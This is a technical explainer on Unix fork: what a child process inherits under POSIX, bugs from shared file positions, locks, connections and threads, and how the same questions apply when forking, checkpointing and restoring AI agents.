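# What Copies Inherit: Unix Fork, Its Bugs, and the Forking of AI Agents

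## What fork does to a process, and what there is to copy in an agent

In Unix and operating systems modelled on it, such as Linux, fork is the request a running program makes to duplicate itself. Two nearly identical programs then carry on from the same line of code. Unix has worked this way for over fifty years. *A fork() in the road* (Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues, 2019) cites a count of 1,304 software packages for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, that call fork, about 7% of the total. Almost every Unix command shell uses it, as do the PostgreSQL database and the Chrome browser.

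A written standard for Unix fork lists what the copy gets, what both processes go on sharing, and what stays with the original. When programmers overlooked these rules, copies hung, wrote their output twice, or produced the same "random" secrets. Software can now also copy an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task, while the task is under way. Whether the Unix rules are a useful guide to copying agents depends first on what there is to copy in each case.

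### Processes, the kernel and memory pages

A program is a set of instructions, usually stored in a file. A process is a running program. The Open Group, the consortium that publishes the Unix standard POSIX, defines a live process as an address space, one or more threads executing in it, and the system resources those threads need. The address space is the memory the process can use, and a thread is a single sequence of instructions being executed.

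The kernel is the core of the operating system and directly controls the processor, the memory and the devices. To read a file or send data over a network, a process makes a request to the kernel called a system call, and fork is one of these calls. The kernel keeps a record of the user each process runs for, the files it has open and the processor time it has used. It also gives each process an identity number, the PID. A PID is unique only while its process exists, and the kernel may later give it to another process.

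The kernel divides memory into fixed-size blocks called pages, commonly 4,096 bytes each. For each process, it keeps a page table that maps the pages of the process's address space to locations in physical memory. Page 12 of one process and page 12 of another can therefore hold different data. The two tables can also point to the same physical page, and fork relies on this to save time and memory.

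### One call, two returns

An ordinary function call returns once. A successful fork returns twice, once in each process, with a different value each time. A few lines of simplified code show the effect:

```
count = 5
r = fork()
if r == 0:
    count = count + 1
    print("child", count)
else:
    print("parent", count, "my child is", r)
```

Suppose the process running this code has PID 29146. It sets `count` to 5 and calls fork. The kernel creates a child process, say 29147, with the same memory contents and the same position in the code. In the child, fork returns 0, so the child takes the first branch and prints 6. In the original process, called the parent, fork returns the child's PID, 29147, so the parent takes the second branch and prints 5. The child's addition has no effect on the parent's `count`.

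The program uses the return value to tell the two processes apart. At the moment of the fork, `count` and every other variable match, so without different values of `r` both processes would run the same branch. The parent receives the child's PID because it can have many children and needs to identify the newest one. The child receives 0 because it has only one parent and can get that parent's PID from the kernel at any time. PIDs are positive, so 0 can't be mistaken for a real one. If the fork fails, because memory is short or the user already has too many processes, the call returns −1 in the parent and no child exists.

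The parent's and child's lines can print in either order. The PIDs above come from Arpaci-Dusseau's sample run in *Interlude*, a chapter of an operating-systems textbook, and in that run the child's line appears first. The kernel's scheduler decides which process gets the processor, so a program cannot usually count on either order.

### Copying only what changes

The Linux manual page *fork(2)* says that parent and child run in separate memory spaces, which have the same content at the time of the fork. Later writes by one do not affect the other. Linux implements this with copy-on-write, in which both processes share the same physical pages until one of them changes a page, and the kernel then copies only that page. Copying every page at the time of the fork would waste much of the work, since many pages never change afterwards.

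When a parent with 1,000 pages forks, the kernel copies its page table, so that both tables point to the same 1,000 physical pages, and marks those pages read-only. When the child tries to write to page 12, the processor stops the write and passes control to the kernel. Without either program having to do anything, the kernel copies page 12 to an unused physical page, points the child's table to the copy, and lets the write go ahead. If the child changes three pages in all and the parent changes none, the kernel copies three, and the machine holds 1,003 pages instead of the 2,000 that full copying would need.

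Fork still has to copy and adjust the page table, which takes longer the larger the parent is. Baumann and colleagues report delays of up to 100 milliseconds in Chrome, and Node.js applications that stalled for seconds. The kernel must also decide how much memory to set aside. In the example, the two processes could still change all 1,000 pages, and the kernel would then need 1,000 more. To guard against running out, a kernel can refuse the fork unless it has that much in reserve. Linux by default lets the fork succeed and, if memory later runs out, kills processes to free some.

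### Where fork came from, and its two uses

The term "fork" goes back to the computer scientist Melvin Conway, and historians usually credit the first implementation to Project Genie, a time-sharing system of the 1960s. In Genie, the child shared its parent's address space by default, and the parent could give it a different one, but fork did not copy memory. Unconditional copying arrived with Unix, and Baumann and colleagues trace it to the limits of the PDP-7 computer. The PDP-7 had no virtual-memory hardware, so Unix ran several processes by swapping them whole between memory and disk. To fork, it wrote the current process out to disk and carried on with the version still in memory as the child. This took 27 lines of assembly code. Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, later supposed that fork was included mainly because it was easy to add without changing much else.

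Programmers call fork for two reasons, according to the rationale in The Open Group's *fork*, the POSIX page for the call. One is to have the same program continue in two processes. A server can read its configuration once and then fork several copies of itself to handle requests. The Redis database forks to save its data. The child has the memory as it stood at the fork and can write it to disk while the parent keeps changing its own copy.

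The other reason to fork is to start a different program. The child soon calls exec, which replaces the program in the calling process with a new one. When a user asks a shell to list a directory and put the result in a file, the shell forks, and the child redirects its own output to the file, then calls exec to become the listing program. The listing program needs no code for redirection. Between fork and exec, the child can change its own settings without disturbing the shell.

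In this second use, most of the copied memory matters only briefly, because exec discards it. When both processes continue running the same program, the child uses the copied memory for as long as it runs. Baumann and colleagues want operating systems to drop fork, because of the drawbacks above and because each new kernel feature needs its own rule for what happens at a fork. They counted 25 special cases in the POSIX standard of the time.

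### What the child gets under POSIX

The current edition, POSIX.1-2024, describes the child as an exact copy of the parent, with exceptions and clarifications that fall into four classes.

| Class | Effect at the fork | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | The child has its own version, which starts out the same | Private memory; file descriptor numbers, unless the program marked them to close on fork; message queue descriptors; user identity and working directory |
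| Shared | Both processes use one underlying object | Open file descriptions, including the position in the file; open message queue descriptions; shared memory; open semaphores |
| Reset | The child has the item, with a new starting value | PID and parent PID; CPU-time counters (zero); pending signals (none); alarms and interval timers (off) |
| Not inherited | The item stays with the parent | Process-owned file locks; memory locks; per-process timers; asynchronous input and output; every thread except the one that called fork |

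A file descriptor is the number a process uses for an open file or connection, and an open file description is the kernel's record that the number refers to. Signals are short notices to a process, such as the interrupt a user sends from the keyboard. A semaphore is a counter that processes use to coordinate. Asynchronous input and output are reads and writes that proceed while the program does something else.

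The line between the last two classes is partly a matter of wording. POSIX describes alarms and interval timers as reset and per-process timers as not inherited, whereas the Linux man-pages list all three as timers the child does not inherit. Either way, no timer the parent set will go off in the child.

Any characteristic that POSIX defines and that is not on The Open Group's list is the same in both processes. Whether the child inherits characteristics that POSIX does not define is "unspecified". Systems also add their own rules. On Linux, for instance, a program can mark a range of memory so that the child does not receive it, or receives it filled with zeros.

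POSIX has no rule for the state of a random-number generator (RNG). A software RNG is deterministic, so its internal state fixes all its future output. That state is normally in the process's private memory, which fork copies to the child. If the parent's generator was about to produce 17, 64 and 5, the child's will produce the same numbers unless one of the two processes first mixes in fresh unpredictable data. The kernel cannot recognise those bytes as special. The same is true of anything a library keeps in memory, which is why Baumann and colleagues warn that libraries must be ready for a fork at any time.

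The kernel cannot duplicate state outside its reach, such as the data and work in progress that a process may have on a graphics processor. Baumann and colleagues conclude that a process using a graphics processor in this way cannot safely fork.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes the loop as follows. The model reads a context, which is text split into word fragments called tokens, and generates more tokens until it produces a marker that ends its turn. If the output contains a request for a tool, such as a shell command or a file operation, the software runs the tool and appends the result to the context. The model then continues from the longer text.

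*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a data-cleaning agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a report of its changes to a local file. Such an agent has seven parts.

The model's weights are the numbers that training produced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model, with its weights fixed, as a function from tokens to tokens with no persistent state. The weights don't record which rows the agent changed ten minutes ago, and one set of weights can serve many agents at once.

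The context is where the model finds that information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls it the agent's working memory and describes its limited size with an inequality:

$$C \ge S + M + T + H + R$$

Here $C$ is the largest number of tokens the model can take. The terms on the right are the system prompt (the standing instructions), text brought in from memory or search, the tool definitions, the history of the conversation, and the space reserved for the next output. The history $H$ grows with every step while $C$ is fixed, so eventually some of the contents must be cut.

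The controlling software, or harness, selects what goes into the model's context, calls the model and passes on its tool requests. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted service, separates the harness from the session, an append-only log of everything that has happened. If a harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last event. The harness can shorten or rearrange events before passing them to the model, so one log can produce different contexts. Similarly, OpenAI's *Agents API* defines an agent as a model with its instructions and tools, and a session as a durable instance of that agent.

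The workspace holds the files the agent works on, often inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands. OpenAI's *Architecture* gives a remote sandbox and the user's laptop as possible locations, and an agent that only answers questions may have no workspace. The model has no access to these files until their text enters the context. According to *Memorix*, ordinary files enter it only when the agent reads them, and a rule file in a subdirectory takes effect only when the agent opens something under that directory. Two agents with identical contexts but different workspaces can therefore behave alike for a while and then diverge.

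Live tool connections exist in running processes, so copying the files does not capture them. *TenonAgent* (2026), a system that shuts down idle sandboxes and rebuilds them later, lists background services, open network sockets, interactive shell sessions and the memory of running interpreters as state that a file copy misses. It rebuilds a sandbox only if later actions depend on none of these, and otherwise leaves the sandbox running. That condition is hard to meet for some work. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes agents that keep a debugger or a chip-design tool open throughout a task. For these agents, returning to an earlier point can mean saving to a file and relaunching the tool.

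Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let the agent act on someone's behalf, and where they are stored varies. In an early design of Anthropic's service, they sat in the same container as the code that the model wrote, so malicious text could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic now keeps the tokens for many tools in a vault outside the sandbox. A separate program fetches the tokens and calls the tool, so neither the model nor the harness handles them.

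The last category is records held by outsiders, such as the rows in the remote database. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "outside world" and includes in it payment systems, mailboxes and the lasting effects of the agent's earlier actions. The service provider owns such records, and the agent can read or change them only through the operations the provider offers.

### Forking and restoring an agent

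An agent fork starts two or more continuations of one agent from the same saved state. A restore returns an agent to an earlier saved state and continues from there. Suppose the data-cleaning agent has corrected 40 records when the harness saves its state. A fork could start one continuation that deletes duplicate customer records and another that merges them, so the user can compare the results. If a single agent tried deletion and got it wrong, a restore would return it to the saved state. Guo and colleagues call a restore a "rollback", and many others call the saved state a checkpoint or a snapshot.

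The saved state rarely includes all seven parts. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and found three main kinds of checkpoint. Some cover the harness's own records, such as the conversation and the progress of the task. Others cover the files in the workspace, and the broadest cover a whole sandbox with its memory and running processes. To describe the result of a restore, Wu and colleagues treat the agent as a set of components, of which a checkpoint covers some subset $K$. In simplified notation, the agent resumes from

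$$X = (S_K,\; R,\; W_{\text{now}})$$

Here $S_K$ stands for the components in $K$, which go back to their saved states. $R$ stands for the agent's remaining components, each of which may keep its present state, restart, or be rebuilt from another source. $W_{\text{now}}$ is the outside world, which the restore leaves unchanged. The result can therefore combine states from different moments. If the data-cleaning agent corrects 10 more records after the save and then returns to the save, its local report lists 40 changes while the database contains 50. Expanding $K$ to include every component of the agent does not fix this mismatch, because the database is outside the agent.

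Merging joins separate continuations back together. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) states that none of the four operations in its title can undo an authorization already given or a tool request already sent. Software can sometimes send a second request that reverses the first. The runtime that Guo and colleagues built records the original values of database rows as the agent changes them, and writes them back on a restore. Such a reversal works only where the service offers a suitable reverse operation and the runtime has kept the information that the operation needs.

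## Shared files, duplicated output and locks the child does not get

Fork gives the child its own file descriptors, but each refers to the same open file description as the parent's. A child can therefore have a private copy of everything in memory and still change the parent's position in a file or interfere with the parent's database connection.

### Descriptor, open file description and file

The kernel creates an open file description each time a program opens a file. The process's descriptor refers to the description, and the description refers to the file itself. Each of these layers holds different information:

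- The descriptor has its own flags, which control whether the kernel closes it at a fork or an exec.
- The open file description holds the current position, which is the byte where the next read or write will start. According to The Open Group's *fcntl*, the POSIX page for the call that changes settings on open files, it also holds the access mode (reading, writing or both) and status flags such as append mode, which sends every write to the end of the file.
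- The file holds the contents.

Fork copies only the descriptors. If the child closes its descriptor 3, for example, the parent's descriptor 3 stays open, but until then both lead to one description with one position. Here the parent writes five bytes and then forks:

```
f = open("log")
write(f, "hello")     # fills bytes 0 to 4; position is now 5
r = fork()
if r == 0:
    write(f, "world") # fills bytes 5 to 9; position is now 10
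else:
    wait()            # until the child has finished
    write(f, "!")     # fills byte 10
```

The file ends up as `helloworld!`. The parent's last write lands at byte 10, although the parent had written only five bytes before it. If the child had moved the position back to 0 before writing, `world` would have replaced `hello`, and the parent's `!` would have landed at byte 5.

Kerrisk's short program *procexec/fork_file_sharing.c* shows the same effect. The child moves the file position to 1000, turns on append mode and exits. The parent has done neither, but when it checks its own descriptor, the position is 1000 and append mode is on.

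This sharing is useful when a user sends the output of several commands to one file. The shell can open the file once and run each command in a child, and each command's output follows the previous one's. If the children had separate positions, each would start at byte 0 and overwrite the previous command's output. Two processes that need separate positions can each open the file themselves, because every opening creates a new description.

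Simultaneous writes are harder. In the 1990s Steve Sommars of AT&T asked WG15, the international committee for POSIX, whether a file must end up with 2N bytes if a parent and child each write N bytes to it, one at a time, through an inherited descriptor. A kernel could let both processes write at byte K before either moved the position to K+1, and one byte would be lost. The committee answered that the 1990 standard did not cover the case but that a proposed revision did.

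### Text written twice

A system call takes time, so the C library does not make one for every piece of text a program prints. It collects the text in a buffer, an area of the process's own memory. The library passes the contents to the kernel when the buffer fills up, when the program asks it to (a flush), or when the program exits normally. Since the buffer is private memory, fork copies it along with any text still waiting inside:

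```
print("total: ")      # 7 bytes, still in the buffer
fork()
exit()                # both processes run this line
```

If the output goes to a file, the file contains `total: total: `. The program printed the text once, but after the fork each process had a buffer with the same seven bytes, and each flushed its buffer on exit. Both copies appear because the processes share a file position, so the first to exit writes bytes 0 to 6 and the second writes bytes 7 to 13. With separate positions, both would have written the same text at byte 0, and the file would contain `total: ` only once.

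This bug is easy to miss in testing. C libraries usually flush output after every line when it goes to a terminal, but wait for a full buffer when it goes to a file. A program that prints a complete line before forking can look correct on the screen and then write that line twice when a user redirects its output to a file.

One remedy is for the parent to flush its buffer just before the fork, so that the child receives an empty one. Another is for the child to call `_exit`, which, unlike `exit`, ends the process without flushing the library's buffers. A successful exec also avoids the problem, since it discards the child's memory. But `_exit` also discards any text the child has printed but not flushed. In the example in the Linux man page for fork, the child therefore prints its line, flushes it and then calls `_exit`. This works because the buffer was empty at the fork; otherwise the child's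 flush would also have written the parent's text.

POSIX leaves it to the programmer to prevent duplicated output after a fork. A participant quoted the rule in the discussion of Palethorpe's *Clarify meaning of "file lock"* (2017), a defect report to the Austin Group, which maintains the standard. In POSIX, a handle is a file descriptor or a buffered stream, and after a fork "two handles exist where one existed before". If both processes might use their handles, the program must first take the same steps as when switching between two handles on one file, which for output usually means flushing the buffer. The rule exempts a process that only calls exec or `_exit`.

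Buffered input can cause a similar problem. The library may read 4,096 bytes from a file when the program has used only the first 10, which leaves the shared position at 4,096. If the child then exits and its library moves the position back to 10, the parent will later read the same bytes again. Blake (2014) wrote on a mailing list, in *fork() + file descriptor bug in 1.7.27*, that Solaris moved the position back, as POSIX required, and that Linux and FreeBSD violated the standard by leaving it alone, though their behaviour was more intuitive.

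### Who owns a lock

Programs that use the same file can take turns by locking it, or a range of bytes within it. Many programs can hold a shared lock on the same bytes at once, usually for reading. An exclusive lock, usually for writing, rules out every other lock on those bytes. These locks are advisory, which means the kernel refuses conflicting lock requests but does not stop a program from writing without a lock.

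POSIX now has two kinds, which differ in their owner and therefore in what fork does to them.

| | Process-owned lock | Lock owned by the open file description |
|---|---|---|
| Holder after a fork | The parent alone | Parent and child together, through their own descriptors |
| Effect between parent and child | The child's conflicting request fails or waits | None, unless each opens the file separately |
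| Release on closing | When the owner closes any descriptor for the file, or ends | When no process has a descriptor for that description any more |

With the second kind, the parent and child share one lock. If the child unlocks the file, the parent loses the lock too. If the parent exits without unlocking the file, the lock remains for as long as the child has its descriptor open, and other programs may keep waiting for it.

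The second kind of lock exists because of the rule for releasing the first. Layton, a Red Hat developer, explained in *add "fd-private" POSIX locks to spec* (2013) that a program can accidentally lose a process-owned lock by opening the same file a second time and closing that second descriptor. A developer of the search library Xapian later described a workaround, which was to fork a separate process just to hold the lock, so that the main program couldn't release it by closing a file. Layton's first proposal dealt only with closing. Another participant pointed to `flock`, an older call whose locks belong to the open file description and pass to children, and Layton adopted its behaviour. Linux added the new locks in version 3.15, and POSIX added them in its 2024 edition.

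Fork could not have copied an exclusive process-owned lock to the child while the parent kept its own, because an exclusive lock means that no other process has any lock on the same bytes. The lock can stay with the parent, move to the child, or become one lock that both hold jointly. Shared locks could be copied, since many processes can hold them at once, and the Austin Group considered whether children should inherit them.

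For a time, POSIX contradicted itself on whether a child inherits file locks. The pages for fork and fcntl said it does not, but the description of `posix_spawn`, which creates a child and starts a new program in it in one call, required locks to "remain unchanged" in the child. Blake (2014), in *children should not inherit fcntl file locks from parent calling posix_spawn*, tested an existing system. A parent (PID 14034) took a shared lock, then checked whether any lock would block an exclusive one. None would, because a process's own lock does not conflict with its new request. Its child (PID 14035) ran the same check through the inherited descriptor, and the system reported a conflicting lock held by 14034. The child had inherited the open file but not the lock. The Austin Group accepted Blake's correction.

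Palethorpe, who worked at SUSE, found that the fork page itself was unclear. It stated that the child did not inherit "file locks", a term the standard had not defined. It could mean locks on files or the locks that a program's threads use to take turns with a buffered stream. "Inherit" could mean any of three things:

- the child receives a copy of the lock's data;
- the child becomes an owner and may use what the parent locked;
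- the lock restricts the child, as it does other processes.

On the last reading, "not inherited" would leave the child free to ignore the parent's lock, while on the ownership reading it means that the lock shuts the child out, as it did in Blake's test. A POSIX test suite followed one interpretation and glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, followed another, so a test that had passed on older versions of glibc began to fail. The Austin Group added a definition of "file lock" and gave stream locks a different name. The 2024 edition also specifies who owns a lock, and its fork page excludes only "process-owned file locks" from inheritance.

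### Two processes on one connection

A process also uses a descriptor for each network connection, so after a fork the parent and child share any connection that was open. Each connection carries a single stream of bytes in each direction, so the server cannot distinguish the parent's bytes from the child's.

Phusion Passenger's *Spawn methods explained* shows how sharing a connection can garble commands. Passenger is a web server that can load an application once and then fork worker processes from it. Suppose the application connects to Memcached, a server that stores data temporarily, before the fork. Two workers inherit the connection, and each needs to send the command `FETCH`. The first has sent `FE` when the processor switches to the second, which sends `F`. Memcached receives `FEF`, which does not begin any valid command. Either worker may also read a reply meant for the other. The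 documentation treats a shared log file as harmless, since the worst result is a jumble of lines.

PostgreSQL's documentation for libpq, the C library for connecting to the database, warns that forking with open connections "can lead to unpredictable results" because parent and child share the same sockets, the kernel's endpoints for the connections. The warning was in the manual for version 9.0 and is still in the manual for version 18, as the copy in begriffs open source's *libpq-connect.html* shows.

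Farina (2012), in *Detecting libpq connections improperly shared via fork()*, wrote that customers of Heroku, a company that hosts applications, reported this problem "all the time", usually because a web server had forked after connecting to the database. Without encryption, a program could run for a long while before two processes used the connection at once, causing an error in which one query seemed to be mixed into another. With encryption, cryptic messages from the encryption library appeared almost immediately.

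Encrypted connections fail sooner because both ends count the messages. The sender uses its count to encrypt each message, and the receiver uses its own count to check it. Suppose the parent has sent seven messages before it forks, so both processes have the count 7 in memory. The parent sends message 8, and the server then expects message 9. The child's count is still 7, so it also sends a message 8. The server's check fails, and the server ends the connection. This happens even if the two processes send their messages at different times.

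Farina asked whether libpq could detect the mistake. Another developer, Andres Freund, suggested storing the PID of the process that opened the connection and reporting an error if a process with a different PID used it. Tom Lane, a longtime PostgreSQL developer, objected that this would add overhead to normal use and would miss the same mistake between threads. It could also break programs that open a connection and hand it to exactly one child, which works if the parent never touches it again.

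The usual remedy is to connect after the fork. If a connection already exists, the child can close its own descriptor without affecting the parent's, but if it logs out over the shared connection, the server ends a session that the parent may still need. *Connection Pooling*, in the documentation for the Python database library SQLAlchemy, therefore recommends that the child discard inherited connections without closing them and open new ones. It also gives code for a PID check like Freund's. *Fork Safety*, written for the Ruby library Sequel, has the parent disconnect before it forks.

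Automatic checks can fail. MongoDB's Ruby driver was supposed to detect a fork and handle it, but one user reported in *Refreshing replica set from a forked process sometimes causes BSON error* that a live service failed a few dozen times a day after switching to forked workers.

### Keeping a descriptor from the child

A program can set two flags on a file descriptor to limit its inheritance. FD_CLOEXEC closes the descriptor when the process calls exec, so the new program does not get it. FD_CLOFORK, new in POSIX.1-2024, keeps the child from inheriting the descriptor at all. A lock owned by the open file description then stays with the parent, because the child has no descriptor through which to hold it. Both flags are off by default when a program opens a file.

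FD_CLOEXEC closes a descriptor only at the exec, so the child has it from the fork until then. Karstens (2020), in *Define close-on-fork flag*, asked for a flag that closes the descriptor at the fork, because in some programs one thread opens files while another starts child processes. Karstens thought that in hindsight fork should have closed all descriptors by default, with a flag to keep some open. A NetBSD developer called that "nonsense" and blamed the design of threads, but did not oppose the close-on-fork flag in principle.

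A program that uses FD_CLOEXEC can still leak a descriptor if it clears the flag at the wrong time. Sjors (2026), in *bugfix*, corrected this mistake in code from the Bitcoin Core project. The parent wanted to pass one end of a connection to a new program, so it cleared the flag on that descriptor and then forked. If another thread started an unrelated program in between, that program received the descriptor too. The parent would then keep waiting for the connection to close, because the unrelated program still had it open. In the corrected version, the intended child clears the flag after the fork. This changes only the child's copy, because the flag belongs to the descriptor and not to the shared description.

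Support for FD_CLOFORK is uneven. *FD_CLOFORK should not be preserved across exec* (Guenther, 2024) and the replies to it list support in Solaris (since version 11.3), its open-source relative illumos, FreeBSD, NetBSD and DragonFly BSD. FreeBSD added the flag to its main development branch in July 2025 with *kern* (Branco, 2025). Guenther, an OpenBSD developer, wrote in June 2025 that OpenBSD would probably follow.

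Guenther reported a fault in the new rule. As published, POSIX.1-2024 keeps FD_CLOFORK set after an exec, so a program could start with the flag already set on its standard output, and any children it forked could not print. In September 2025 the Austin Group approved a correction that makes exec clear the flag.

Linux does not support FD_CLOFORK, according to Harvard CS50's copy of the fcntl manual page. When Karstens submitted an implementation in 2020, one kernel developer rejected "this patch series, and the entire concept", and Brauner (2020) agreed. A Linux server that forks copies of itself and never calls exec therefore needs its own code to close unwanted descriptors in each child.

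## Forking a program that is doing several things at once

A process can have several threads, which run at the same time and use the same memory. Fork copies all of that memory but only the thread that called it. If another thread was halfway through changing some data, the child gets the half-changed data and has no thread to finish the change.

### A lock with no one to release it

Threads that share data have to take turns using it. Suppose a program keeps a list of jobs and a separate count of them. A thread that adds the eighth job must also raise the count from 7 to 8, and between the two steps the count doesn't match the list. To keep other threads out during that gap, programmers use a mutex, a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. The thread locks the mutex, makes both changes and then unlocks it. Any other thread that tries to lock it in the meantime has to wait.

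The kernel tracks file locks, but an ordinary mutex is a few bytes in the process's own memory. Fork copies those bytes unchanged, whether the mutex is locked or unlocked.

Smith (2009), in *Issue6721*, reported that Python programs could hang for this reason. Python's logging module, which programs use to record what they are doing, has a lock so that only one thread writes at a time. Suppose thread B is writing a log message when thread A forks:

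| Step | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B locks the logging mutex and starts to write | Does not exist yet |
| 2 | A calls fork | Starts with A and a copy of the mutex, marked as locked |
| 3 | B finishes writing and unlocks the mutex | The copy of the mutex stays locked |
| 4 | A logs a message as usual | A tries to log a message and waits for the mutex |

In the child, A waits forever because only B would have unlocked the mutex, and B doesn't exist there. B does unlock it in the parent, but that changes only the parent's memory. Programmers call this a deadlock. The child stops without crashing or reporting an error.

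If A had forked a moment earlier or later, the child would have worked. Smith noted that the deadlock is more likely on a busy machine, where the processor often switches away from a thread while it holds the lock. A program can therefore pass its tests and then hang under load. In 2011 another Python developer, Antoine Pitrou, hit the same problem with the lock on standard output because of a couple of debugging statements he had added.

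The child could mark the mutex as unlocked and continue, but B may have been partway through changing the data that the mutex protects. If B had added the eighth job but not yet updated the count, the child would find eight jobs and a count of 7. The *pthread_atfork(3p)* page of the POSIX Programmer's Manual calls resetting the mutex unsatisfactory because it leaves open how to repair the data.

### Copying one thread or all of them

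The Open Group's rationale for fork describes two options for the POSIX thread rules. One is to copy only the calling thread, which causes the problem above. The other is to copy every thread, with a call named forkall. With forkall, the child in the logging example would have its own copy of B, which would finish the message and unlock the child's mutex.

But B's copy would also repeat whatever B was about to do outside the process's memory. B and its copy would each write the rest of the log message to the shared file. If a thread was waiting to read from a network connection, its copy would wait too, and each might get part of the data. To avoid this, the parent would have to coordinate with all such threads before calling forkall. Some threads might also be in the middle of a system call that makes no sense in the child. The Open Group considered adding forkall to the standard but rejected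 it.

Solaris had a version of forkall, and some programmers still want one. A participant in *Concerns regarding deprecation of "fork()" with alive threads*, a discussion among Python developers, argued that copying every thread is better than copying only one, while accepting that no fork can copy the file system or the network. They wanted to clone a running Python process, try something in the clone and throw it away. Ordinary fork would do that with little overhead, but scientific Python programs often have several threads.

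In the child, POSIX treats every thread except the one that called fork as if it had never existed. When Weimer (2017) asked in *Clarify if fork preserves thread resources* what happens to the other threads' private memory, the Austin Group replied that these threads "simply don't exist in the child". They therefore never end there, and none of their clean-up code runs. Under the 2024 edition, the system may remove or reuse their private memory, so the child should not follow a pointer into it that the calling thread received before the fork.

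### What the child may do before exec

POSIX cannot guarantee that the child's data is consistent, so after a process with several threads forks, the child may call only async-signal-safe functions until it successfully calls exec. The term comes from signal handlers, the functions that run when a signal arrives. A signal can interrupt a program at any point, even halfway through printing a line, so a handler must not call anything that depends on the interrupted work being complete. A forked child has the same problem because the missing threads may have been partway through their work when the process forked.

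The permitted list includes basic system calls, such as those for writing to a descriptor or closing it, which are enough for a shell-style redirection before exec. The list omits `malloc`, the standard C function for allocating memory, which rules out most library code. Baumann and colleagues cite memory allocation as a common case of the deadlock, since one thread may hold the allocator's lock when another forks. Some C libraries, including glibc, keep their allocators working in the child, but POSIX does not require it. A program that replaces the standard allocator with a faster one can lose that protection.

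The 2024 edition closed two gaps in this rule. One was that earlier editions lifted the restriction once the child had called exec, even if the call failed. A program could call exec on a directory, which always fails, and then call any function.

The other gap concerned who owns a mutex that is locked at the moment of the fork, a question Riegel raised in 2017 in *mutex/rwlock ownership after fork is unclear*. If the program set up the mutex for use by several processes, the parent alone now keeps it. If the mutex is an ordinary one, any operation on it by the child has undefined behaviour, meaning that POSIX does not define the result. This applies even when the process has only one thread and that thread locked the mutex. Some systems store the owner's thread ID in the mutex, and the child's thread may have a different ID, so the system may not recognise it as the owner.

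### Fork handlers

POSIX provides `pthread_atfork` for protecting data during a fork. A program or library can use it to register up to three functions, called fork handlers. The prepare handler runs in the parent just before the fork. Afterwards, the parent handler runs in the parent and the child handler runs in the child.

The designers expected the prepare handler to lock every mutex that mattered, and the other two handlers to unlock them. In the logging example, A could not fork until B had finished its message. The child would then start with complete data and a mutex that its own thread had locked.

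For this to work, every lock in the process must be covered by a handler, including locks inside other people's libraries. The fork may have to wait a long time for a busy lock. The handlers must also take the locks in an order consistent with the rest of the program. Suppose thread B holds lock 1 and needs lock 2, while the prepare handler holds lock 2 and needs lock 1. Neither can continue, so the parent hangs as well.

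Smith (2018), in *bpo-6721*, fixed Python's logging deadlock by taking all the logging locks before a fork and releasing them afterwards. Some programs then began to hang because their logging code took two of those locks in a different order from the fork handler. Smith wrote in 2019 that the fix had "failed and introduced an alternate form of deadlock" in programs that had avoided the original one by luck. The replacement, *bpo-36533*, gives the child fresh logging locks instead of taking the old ones before the fork.

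Fork handlers have other weaknesses. Colascione (2014) reported in *pthread_atfork orphans handlers in unloaded shared libraries* that a program can unload a library and leave its handlers registered. Karstens complained in *Require fork handlers to be called in certain conditions* that POSIX did not define whether the handlers run when a program starts another with a call such as `posix_spawn`.

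The intended use of pthread_atfork() also breaks POSIX's rules, because unlocking a mutex is not async-signal-safe. A child handler that unlocks one in a process with several threads therefore has undefined behaviour. Clare (2014), in *highlight the dangers of using pthread_atfork()*, had this warning moved to a more prominent place and a notice added that a future edition might deprecate the function. According to the Linux manual's *pthread_atfork(3)*, restoring a consistent state is "generally too difficult to be practicable".

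POSIX used to list fork as async-signal-safe, so a signal handler could call it. Brown (2009) pointed out in *Is it correct to list fork as an async-signal safe interface* that fork runs fork handlers, which usually take locks. A library may register these handlers without the programmer knowing. POSIX.1-2024 therefore no longer requires fork to be async-signal-safe, and it adds `_Fork`, which is async-signal-safe and runs no fork handlers. A library that relies on a fork handler, for example to reseed a random-number generator, is not notified when a program calls `_Fork`.

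### Should programs stop using fork?

Baumann and colleagues give the trouble with threads as one reason to drop fork. As a first step, they want programmers to stop using it in new code and remove it from existing programs. Kernels could then leave any emulation of it to other software. They think most programs that fork to run a different program should use a spawn call instead. The parent then specifies what the new process should get, and the kernel builds it without copying the parent.

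"A fork() in the road" recommends `posix_spawn` partly for its speed. Fork slows down as the parent grows, but `posix_spawn` took about half a millisecond on a desktop computer running Ubuntu, whatever the parent's size. The paper also points out that Apache, Chrome and PostgreSQL all have Windows versions that do not fork. Yet a count of Ubuntu packages found 1,304 that called fork and only 41 that used `posix_spawn`.

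Their other main evidence comes from K42, a research operating system that some of them helped build. They decided that any process should be able to fork quickly at any time, so every component that might support a running process needed its own code for forking, even if the programs using it had no reason to fork. In hindsight, they would have limited fork to processes with one thread. This is a first-hand account of one system, and it supports restricting fork at least as well as removing it.

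The Linux news site LWN linked to the paper in *Microsoft Research* (2019), and its readers argued about it at length. Several defended the gap between fork and exec, in which the child can run any code to set itself up. A spawn call offers only the settings that the call's designers thought of. One commenter called the `posix_spawn` family "a horrible tentacular monster" that was growing and still could not handle every case.

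Baumann and colleagues had partly conceded this. They list settings that `posix_spawn` cannot change, such as terminal attributes, and propose cross-process calls to handle them. The parent would create an empty process, use system calls to set up its memory and files from outside, and then start it. Another LWN commenter objected that Linux already lets debuggers control other processes in a similar way, but few people want to build on that. Others replied that the debugging interface is slow and awkward, so its unpopularity is weak evidence against a better one. One of them, who was already building cross-process calls for Linux, found them powerful but had to write new code to track which process each file descriptor belonged to.

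Some readers argued that the designers of threads should have made them work with fork, which is older. That may be historically fair, but it does not help programmers who don't know that their libraries start threads.

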